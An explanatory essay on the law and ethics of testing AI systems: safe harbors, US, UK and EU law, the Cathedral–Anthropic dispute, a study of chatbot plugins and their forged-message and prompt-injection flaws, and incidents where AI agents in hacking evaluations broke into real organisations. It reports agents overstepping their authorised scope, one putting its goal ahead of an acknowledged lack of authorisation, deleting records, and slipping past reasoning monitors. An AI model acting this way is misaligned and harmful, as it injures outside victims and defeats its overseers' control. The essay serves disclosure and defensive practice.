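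HackerOne also addresses disputes between companies and researchers. It says protection should apply from the start of the research, not from when researchers accept terms while submitting a report. The company should not decide alone whether an act was in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to the best practices of security research.

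These rules are sensible, but they may not protect a finder accused of bad faith, who needs protection most. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, because it holds that the safe harbor never applied in that case. A company that believes a finder acted in bad faith can therefore say that it isn't withdrawing any protection. HackerOne's guidance doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so it may still end up in court. HackerOne gives extortion as an example of bad faith, so an accusation like the one Pen Test Partners reported from Eurostar can put a finder's safe harbor at risk.

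Adopting a safe harbor does not widen a programme's scope either. The table gives examples of acts that one set of rules allows but another may prohibit.

| What the finder does | What may allow it | What it may still break |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account | Computer-crime law, since the company let the finder use the service | The terms of service |
| Finds a flaw within scope and tells a journalist before the company agrees | The policy's rules on testing | The bounty's rules on disclosure |
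| Enters a company's systems through a supplier's software | The company's disclosure policy | The supplier's terms, and computer-crime law |
| Tests a server in another country | The law where the finder lives | The law where the server is |

### Why a company cannot consent for everyone

The third row of the table matters especially for AI systems, because they are rarely one company's work. A deployer may rent its model from a developer, store its data with a cloud provider and connect the system to a sales database that a fourth company runs. The deployer can waive its own claims, but it generally cannot authorise an outsider to break into a supplier's software.

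HackerOne's AI safe harbor reflects this limit by applying only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Anthropic likewise asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each affected organisation. Anthropic's published principles for its own bug-hunting with AI tools cover closed-source software only where it has obtained "appropriate authorization".

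A company may promise not to sue a finder who reads a customer's messages, but the customer has made no such promise. The company's consent also doesn't settle its own duties to that customer. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws leave unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a clear statement of authorisation may help to distinguish a researcher's access from a breach. Such a statement can't guarantee that the law will treat the access that way.

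### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 involved most of these limits. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded the company months earlier. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report.

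The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administrative and sales work, not through Claude, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Post's story. The 12-hour figure covers only the successful phase, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* observed. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

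Cathedral said the data included meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, which it said held some business contact details for customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights, which are the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of a model.

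The two accounts of the data are compatible. Cathedral emphasised how sensitive it was, and Anthropic emphasised what the agents had not reached. Anthropic's list might not do much to reassure staff whose pay details a startup's agents could see.

Anthropic said that the startup Cathedral had not fully followed the rules of the bounty programme and had not honestly disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. It said it had also reported the findings through Anthropic's testing programme earlier in October and notified the suppliers whose software it exploited. For security reasons, it did not name the suppliers publicly.

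Press accounts differ on what kind of programme this was. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) called it an authorised vulnerability disclosure programme and stated as fact that Cathedral had worked under it. Le Monde Informatique attributed that claim to Cathedral, and 凤凰网 called the programme a bug bounty. The type matters because a bounty can impose conditions that a general disclosure policy does not.

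Anthropic's charge, as reported, does not identify the rule that Cathedral broke. One possibility, based on Anthropic's published policies, is the requirement to do no more than prove that a vulnerability exists. Opening one internal document would arguably have proved that, and the reported data covers several kinds of record. Another possibility is the rule against telling third parties before Anthropic confirms in writing. A senior official told the Post that Cathedral's report had circulated inside the government, and the Post had a draft. If Anthropic had not agreed to either, Cathedral broke that rule, even if all of its testing was permitted.

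Cathedral appeals to best practice, the standard that HackerOne recommends for such disagreements, but an outsider cannot apply it here without logs of what the agents opened and copied, which neither side has published. Anthropic is better placed to know what happened on its own systems. A spokesperson said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," and added that Anthropic had shut off the access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest.

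The other argument was about what the break-in meant. In its draft, Cathedral described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, and said that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced organisations. The official called Cathedral's team "a bunch of kids" and told the Post that if they could break in, China might not be far behind. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security.

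On the reported facts, Anthropic has the stronger argument on that point. Slack conversations about unreleased models could be valuable to a foreign competitor, but nothing reported so far shows a route from the sales and HR systems to the model weights. The break-in is good evidence that a competent attacker could learn a lot about Anthropic's staff and plans, but much weaker evidence that the attacker could steal a model.

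Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found significant problems. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks everywhere, but that the findings exposed shortcomings in how Anthropic managed its suppliers, and that the company could have done better at a hard task. His judgment is more useful than either side's because he works for neither. But he was assessing the quality of the findings, which can be important even if the researchers broke the rules to get them.

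Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and at least three federal agencies had hired it. It had raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation. Co-founder Gavin Kliger had been chief data officer at the Pentagon, which had barred Anthropic from federal systems earlier in 2026 after a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A person familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security challenges facing leading American AI developers. Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for care.

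The suppliers are almost absent from the public argument, although the flaws were in their products. Telling a supplier about a break-in afterwards is good practice, but it is not the same as getting permission beforehand. Some of these suppliers may have had disclosure policies that allowed the work, but outsiders cannot check while the suppliers remain unnamed. Anthropic could not repair the suppliers' software itself, so it switched the tools off until they confirmed a fix.

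An AI safe harbor would not have settled much here either. The agents were AI systems, but they targeted conventional business tools, so the older kind of safe harbor would have applied, and only at companies that had offered one.

### The law in the United States

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company that suffers enough loss can also sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use, and the Court held that this misuse was not a crime under the Act. It did not decide whether a written policy alone, without a technical barrier, can make part of a system off limits.

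That decision is reassuring for a finder who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account, though it does not address AI. The finder uses a service that the company has opened to them and gets it to produce forbidden text. A finder who gets into a company's database through an unsecured entry point has a much weaker case, because the lack of security does not give them permission to enter.

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. It also told them not to treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a crime by itself. This policy is the most important protection American security researchers have, but it only guides prosecutors' discretion, so a later administration can change it. It also does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

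How well it fits AI research is also unclear. The department's definition of good-faith research centres on security flaws, but many AI tests look for bias, dangerous advice or other bad behaviour that involves no break-in. HackerOne asked the department for more guidance. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the existing language had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

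Copyright law is a separate problem because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office.

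The Copyright Office refused the exemption from section 1201 because it found that the researchers' troubles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, which an exemption would not remove. It did not conclude that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was illegal or undesirable. The decision strengthens the case for voluntary safe harbors, since a company can waive its own terms of service and the Copyright Office cannot.

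### Britain and the rest of Europe

British finders have less protection. Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to protect computer material from unauthorised access or modification. A person commits the basic offence by trying to gain access they know is unauthorised, even if they cause no damage and have no bad motive. Campaigners warned in Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) that each delay in reforming the Act was holding back the country's ability to defend itself.

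The government has agreed that the law needs changing. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for such a defence within a year of another cyber bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The King's Speech in May included reform of the Act but no draft text, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. The change is not yet law. It is expected in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

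In May, people briefed on the plans told The Record that the proposed defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop once they found a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real or working out how serious it was. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the workforce.

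Under that version, Pen Test Partners would have had little protection for its work on Eurostar's chatbot, because it manipulated the messages the chatbot received. A finder who followed the rules exactly could report only that something looked wrong, and companies routinely want proof before they act. The accredited researcher would also have to run the test in person. Officials had not addressed whether an AI agent's work would count, so a British firm that used an agent like CodeWall's would take a considerable risk.

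The government worries that criminals would use a broad defence as cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none of them has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The lack of reports doesn't prove there was no trouble, but it does put the burden on the government to explain why Britain would be different. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

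The European Union has largely left the question to its member states, and the strongest protections are in national law. Since 2023 Belgian law has let people look for vulnerabilities in systems in Belgium without the owner's consent. They must do no more than is necessary, report to both the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before they publish. The CyberUp Campaign, a British reform campaign, presents Portugal as a model in *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations*. Portugal changed its law in late 2025 to exempt researchers who aim only to find and report vulnerabilities, keep their actions proportionate and seek no financial gain beyond their normal professional pay.

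The Portuguese condition about money could be a problem for startups that hack famous companies to advertise a product. The condition clearly allows an employee's salary, but it is less clear whether it allows a startup to gain customers from the resulting headlines, and a court might have to decide.

These laws protect the finder from prosecution whether or not the owner agrees, which no company's promise can do. But each law applies only in its own country. A chatbot's website, model and customer database can be in three different countries, and a finder in Lisbon may not know which of them a test will reach.

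### How much the legal risk matters

Longpre and Appel argue that the lack of legal protection is one reason many researchers keep AI flaws to themselves, or report them to only one developer when several are affected. They were promoting a proposal, as were Klyman and colleagues, and HackerOne sells the programmes that its safe harbors are meant to improve. Longpre and Appel's explanation is plausible, but unsent reports are hard to count.

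Sceptics have long objected that the evidence consists of anecdotes. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues responded to this objection in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). They asked a range of companies for explicit permission to test their products, and surveyed researchers about their fears and experience of legal threats. But asking for permission shows only a company's attitude before anyone has found anything. Anthropic, for example, had invited testing in writing but later accused Cathedral of breaking the rules.

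Some evidence suggests that British law changes behaviour even without prosecutions. Industry bodies told The Record that some firms route sensitive research through countries with clearer rules. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation told a senior police officer that they were worried about prosecution. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups responded that a firm cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance.

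HackerOne advises finders to ask before doing anything borderline. Asking is easy when one company owns everything within reach, and a written answer is far more useful than arguing later about what the policy meant. It is harder with an AI agent, which may move from one company's software to another's in minutes. Unless the finder has set the agent to stop before it crosses over, it will have entered the second company's system before anyone can ask.

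## Limiting harm while the test runs

A finder with every necessary permission can still hurt people. A live chatbot keeps serving customers during an attack, and its owner keeps paying for the messages. Some damage, such as exposing a stranger's address to the finder, can't be undone. Finders therefore need to choose safeguards before they send the first message.

| Harm | How a test can cause it | Main safeguard | What the safeguard can miss |
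|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed personal data | The finder opens real records to prove that outsiders can reach them | The finder's own accounts and planted records, and a rule to stop at the first real one | The first real record, which the finder has already seen |
| Changed records | The attack writes to a database or sets off a tool that does | Changing only records the finder planted | Side effects that outsiders cannot see |
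| Outages | The test sends more requests than the service can handle | A limit on requests per minute | A single request that crashes the service |
| Costs | The deployer pays for every message the chatbot answers | A cap on the total number of messages | How close the owner already is to a spending limit |
| Effects on other people's sessions | Text planted by the finder stays in the material the chatbot reads | Planting it only in a copy of the product | Whether the attack works on the live product |

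These safeguards hinder a test very little when the finder knows exactly what they want to prove. To check whether one customer can read another's conversations, for example, the finder can open two accounts, type an invented sentence into one and try to retrieve it from the other. If the sentence comes back, the flaw is real. The vendor can then work out from its own database how many conversations were exposed, without the finder reading any of them.

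A stopping rule should specify events that anyone would recognise, such as the first appearance of a real person's name, the first contact with another company's server, or the first error the test may have caused. "Stop when the point is proved" is a weaker rule, because a finder who hopes to publish will be tempted to keep gathering evidence.

Deleting the data protects the people in it but can destroy the finder's evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete the content once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, but keep a log of when each request was sent, from which account, and how much data came back. The vendor can compare that log with its own records. Without a log, there is only the finder's word for a claim like Cathedral's that it kept its access to the minimum.

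Testers can easily overlook the costs they impose on a site's owner. A few hundred automated messages could use up a small shop's OpenAI quota, and its chatbot would then stop answering customers. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) spot-checked 200 websites that appeared to have an AI chatbot and found 13 whose chatbot had used up its quota.

### The chatbot plugin study

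Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that let website owners install a chatbot built on a commercial model. They identified sites using the plugins by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they did not have to contact the sites. The August 2024 archive contained 10,417 websites with one of the plugins, and by April 2025 there were 17,474.

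The team then set up the plugins on its own website. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the visitor's version of the conversation without checking it, so a visitor could forge earlier messages. Most of the eight also accepted forged instructions that appeared to come from the chatbot's owner. Fifteen plugins could copy a site's pages into the chatbot's reference material without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews, so an attacker could hide instructions in a review.

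The researchers decided on ethical grounds not to post such a review on a real shop's website, although that would have been the most direct way to measure the second problem. The text would have stayed there, and customers asking about the product could have received the attacker's answer. Instead, the researchers picked 100 online shops at random, found 36 that displayed customer reviews, and asked those shops' chatbots no more than five questions each about what the reviewers had said. Thirteen chatbots gave details from the reviews. This shows that outsiders' text was reaching 13% of the chatbots in the sample, but not how many of them would have followed a hidden instruction.

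The team was just as careful with tools, the functions that let a chatbot do things such as search the web or send a notification. Asking a live chatbot about its tools could trigger one. One plugin revealed its active tools in the web page's code, so the researchers read that code instead and counted 144 chatbots with tools.

They did exploit live sites in one part of the study. They sent forged messages to 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used the most popular plugin, to see whether the chatbots would reveal their system prompts. Asking for the prompt directly worked 1% of the time, while the two kinds of forged message worked 56% and 55%. In all, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts.

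The researchers describe their precautions for this experiment in one paragraph of the paper, which has no separate ethics section. Every request included the team's contact details and came from an address that led to a page describing the research and how to opt out. The researchers kept the data within the team and worked only in their own temporary sessions. They avoided lasting changes, apart from entries in the plugin's logs. They do not state in that paragraph how long they kept the data.

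These precautions did more to protect the owners' systems than to give the owners a choice. The plugin's maker ran a bug bounty, but the owners of the 300 sites had not agreed to anything. Messages to this plugin go through its maker's servers, so the contact details probably never reached most of those owners. An owner who did see the details could have opted out of later tests, but the first test would already have been over.

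A smaller sample would also have been enough. With 300 sites, the 95% margin of error on the 56% figure is about 6 percentage points. With 100 it would have been about 10, and even 30 sites would have been enough to distinguish 56% from 1%. The team also wanted real system prompts for later experiments. Three standard templates each accounted for more than a quarter of the prompts it found, so 100 sites would almost certainly have turned up all three.

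The researchers tested the attacks that could do more damage in a simulation built with a water-bottle company's product pages. They tried to make the simulated chatbot write computer code, which a real site's owner would have to pay for, and send a malicious link to a company's staff. They ran each attack ten times on each of 11 models. Chatbots did unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when a plugin accepted forged messages, and in 0% to 25% when it did not.

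*Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, appears to have outlined a test of five such tasks on the vulnerable websites themselves. The team lost little by moving that work to a simulation, because they mainly wanted to know how models respond to forged messages, and the simulation used the same commercial models that real sites use.

In October 2024 the team reported the forgery flaw to the makers of all eight affected plugins. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin had fixed the flaw by December, which protected thousands of sites. Another maker said that some of its customers' workflows depended on modifying messages, so it only added a warning to its logs. The rest had either not replied or not yet acted when the paper came out. The team also told two makers about the risk from customer reviews, and neither did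 anything to reduce it.

Without exploiting anyone's site, the researchers learned how common the plugins were, which ones had the flaws and which models resisted attack. They needed live attacks only to find out what settings real owners used and how often the forgery worked against those settings.

### How AI agents in security tests reached real organisations

The Santa Barbara researchers decided what their software would send to each site. In tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI chose its own steps, and in July 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The companies had been measuring how well their models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in exercises that should have had no open connection to the internet.

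On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had started looking for ways to cheat. They used previously unknown software flaws to get online, then combined further flaws with exposed login details to break into Hugging Face.

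In its later technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, with login details they had found in public. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI named one of the affected companies, the cloud provider Modal, where the agents had taken over a customer's application. It quoted Modal's statement that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI referred to the company whose service had stored the data only as "Organization 1".

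OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, led OpenAI to discover its own role.

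METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It warned that it had relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" but puts the goal first, while others refuse to take part.

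OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six of the runs. Anthropic had told its model Claude that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Claude got into three organisations' systems using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

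In the most serious case, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a September follow-up that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Another incident spread to companies the model had not targeted. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

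Hugging Face had caught its intruder, but at least two of the three victims of Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing. Anthropic notified all three on 27 July and had reached those two by the time it published. It named Irregular and PyPI but none of the victims. Its description still included details people could search for, and Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14* that an outsider later identified the package.

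Anthropic's first search had also missed some records. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect a few such cases, and the rate can be much higher when agents have open access to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed that access in a test from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* says its agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

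AISI found 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, but all of them failed and AISI knew of no harm (Willison, 2026). They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

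Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since expanded its monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, tightened the isolation of its test machines, and now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

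### Setting limits before an agent starts

Anthropic's incidents may have happened because the test environments were badly set up. The same partner had built all four exercises, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated this as evidence of a problem in the supply chain for AI testing. Anthropic said in July that the incidents looked more like operational failures than model failures.

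By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. They also said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. AISI's test supports the later view, since its agents had internet access by design and still targeted people they should have left alone.

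None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents told the agent what it was allowed to attack. Adding that instruction is the obvious remedy, but the company's later experiments suggest that it quickly loses its effect. Researchers replayed parts of the package incident and added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

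A finder who uses an agent needs limits that the agent cannot override. A filter between the agent and the internet can block every address except those on an agreed list. The agent should have logins only for test accounts, and it should shut down automatically when it reaches a cap on requests or spending. Someone with the authority to stop the run should be on duty throughout, including overnight.

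The agent also needs a way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face attack. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A finder can reduce this pressure on the agent by accepting "no flaw found" as a result.

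None of these limits is complete. A list of addresses will not protect other customers whose data is on the same server, and it may not stop the agent from entering a supplier's software that runs there. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the package incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, so a finder should trust checks on the agent's actions more than checks on its explanations.

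### Whether good intent excuses accidental access

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing how dangerous AI models were, which protects the public, and none of them wanted to attack a stranger. It seems unfair to treat them like burglars, and Britain's basic hacking offence also covers only people who knowingly intrude.

But good intentions did not make the intrusions less harmful to the victims. Hugging Face had to contain the attack, work out what the intruder had done and replace stolen credentials, as it would have after a criminal attack. The company whose records Claude deleted lost them regardless of what anyone at Anthropic intended.

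It also matters whether the accident was foreseeable. Good intent is a much better excuse for the first such accident than for later ones. In OpenAI's case, people chose to switch off the safeguards, let the run continue after the June alert and restart the tests in July, so its description of the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed" is true only of the individual steps. Anthropic could have checked whether its test machines were online. AISI began its test four days after OpenAI publicly reported that agents in a similar exercise had attacked a real company.

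The same reasoning applies to security firms, as it did to CodeWall's choice of McKinsey. The person who launches an agent sets its limits and can switch it off, so they should answer for what it does, even when it takes a step they would never have chosen. Whoever built the model or the test environment may share the blame, but the victim should not have to work out how to divide it before getting help.

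A practical argument for leniency is that harsh punishment for accidents would give the next developer a reason not to look for them. Two of Anthropic's victims would probably never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not searched its records and told them. METR similarly worried that its own report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after a serious incident.

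Leniency should therefore depend on how the finder behaves. Someone who set enforceable limits, stopped at the first sign of trouble and told the victim promptly has a good claim to be spared punishment. They should still pay for the damage and help repair it. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though Irregular had run the test environment. A finder whose agent accidentally enters someone else's system should take responsibility in the same way.

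## Reporting the finding to those who can fix it

After a test, the finder has to report the result to someone who can act on it, but with an AI product it can be hard to tell who that is. A shop's chatbot may run on a plugin from one company and a model from another, and the shop's owner may control little more than a page of settings.

### Working out who can fix it

The first report should go to whoever controls the part that has to change. A finder can often identify them by trying the same attack in the model developer's own chatbot, if the developer's rules allow it. If the attack works there too, the model probably needs fixing. If it works only on the shop's site, the fault is more likely in the plugin or the settings, although the developer's chatbot may have extra filters that hide a weakness in the model.

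Preventing the forged messages in the Santa Barbara plugin study was clearly the plugin makers' responsibility, because shop owners could not do it and the messages looked genuine by the time they reached the model. Responsibility for other flaws is more divided.

| Flaw | Who can repair it | Who else can reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin accepts forged messages | The plugin maker | Site owners, by switching the chatbot off |
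| A chatbot obeys instructions hidden in customer reviews | The plugin maker, by separating reviews from the owner's text, and the developer, by making the model harder to fool | Site owners, by keeping reviews out of the chatbot's material |
| A jailbreak gets weapons advice from a model | The developer | Other developers whose models fall for the same technique |
| A deployer's server shows strangers' conversations | The deployer | Customers, once they know |

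When thousands of sites share a flaw, writing to all their owners would reveal it to many strangers before a fix exists. It makes sense to tell the plugin maker first, then tell more people if the maker doesn't act. For example, after two plugin makers failed to act on the warning about customer reviews, shop owners had a stronger claim to be told, because some of them could have protected their customers.

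Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that a company building on someone else's model should either forward relevant reports to the developer or tell finders which AI services it uses and where to report flaws in them. Otherwise an outsider may have to guess which model is behind a chatbot. A web address can also mislead finders about where to send a report. Anthropic excludes from its disclosure policy any system that a third party owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic domain, and expects finders to follow the third party's own procedure.

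### What a usable report contains

A vendor's engineers usually need to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, this is difficult with generative AI because when a reported prompt doesn't work, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred tries.

If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. A finder who writes "this worked in 6 of 600 attempts" saves the engineer from giving up too early. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of bad outputs include statistics on how often those outputs appear. They also recommend recording the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates.

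Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports also need to include the model's version, how the finder accessed it, and where the finder was, since local laws differ. Anthropic asks that each report cover one vulnerability and give its type, severity, location and possible impact, along with evidence such as logs or screenshots.

Anthropic also asks about any plans to publish, which are easy to forget to mention. Organisations that handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing about these plans is critical for deciding what to fix first. Of the forms Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about them.

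Finders who use AI agents have an extra duty to check their reports. Anthropic's bounty rules, posted on HackerOne in May 2026, allow the company to close scanner-generated or AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical. The finder must validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. This is reasonable because an agent can produce plausible reports much faster than a security team can read them, and false reports may delay the review of a real flaw.

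Some evidence should stay out of the report. If an image model produces sexual material involving children, possessing the result can be a crime, even when the image is synthetic. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned finders about this. If a model gives weapons advice, a finder can describe the technique and black out the dangerous parts of the answer until the vendor provides a secure way to send them.

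### How many vendors will take the report

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from the market research firm Gartner's product lists. They searched bounty platforms, the wider web and the companies' own sites. For 96 vendors, or 36%, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 21 offered just an email address or similar contact. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies.

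Model developers did much better than average, as 8% had no reporting channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Among makers of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The researchers left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website, so the figures don't show how easily someone who finds a flaw could report it to a shop or a train operator.

They then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaw.

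| Kind of flaw | Times policies mention it | Times they accept it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction, or copying a model through its answers | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These shares are easy to misread because they exclude policies that don't mention the flaw in question. Only three of the 264 vendors, about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreaks. For most of the others, a finder would have to send the report to find out how the vendor would respond.

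Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by what an attacker could achieve, such as reading another customer's data. In their policies, they accepted 91% of the flaws they described this way. A finder who used prompt injection to read a stranger's messages should therefore begin the report by saying that they could read the messages, then explain the technique.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) explained how to report at least some AI flaws. The 115 silent vendors (44%) had policies that did not address AI flaws. The remaining 103 (39%) were restrictive. Most of these had no reporting channel, and only seven had a channel but explicitly refused AI reports.

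The profiles are only a rough guide to how a vendor will behave. The proactive group includes Google, which sends jailbreak reports elsewhere, and eight "back channel" vendors that offer a form or email address, but no payment, for reporting problems they don't count as security flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was in the silent group but had repaired a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI was one of the back channel vendors but has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent. OpenAI's staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so the finder doesn't have to classify it correctly.

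Most vendors still don't accept reports of many kinds of harmful output. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so the 41% partly reflects what people find newsworthy. Even so, the gap is large enough that a vendor's security policy is a poor guide to what might harm its users.

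### Sending one report to several companies

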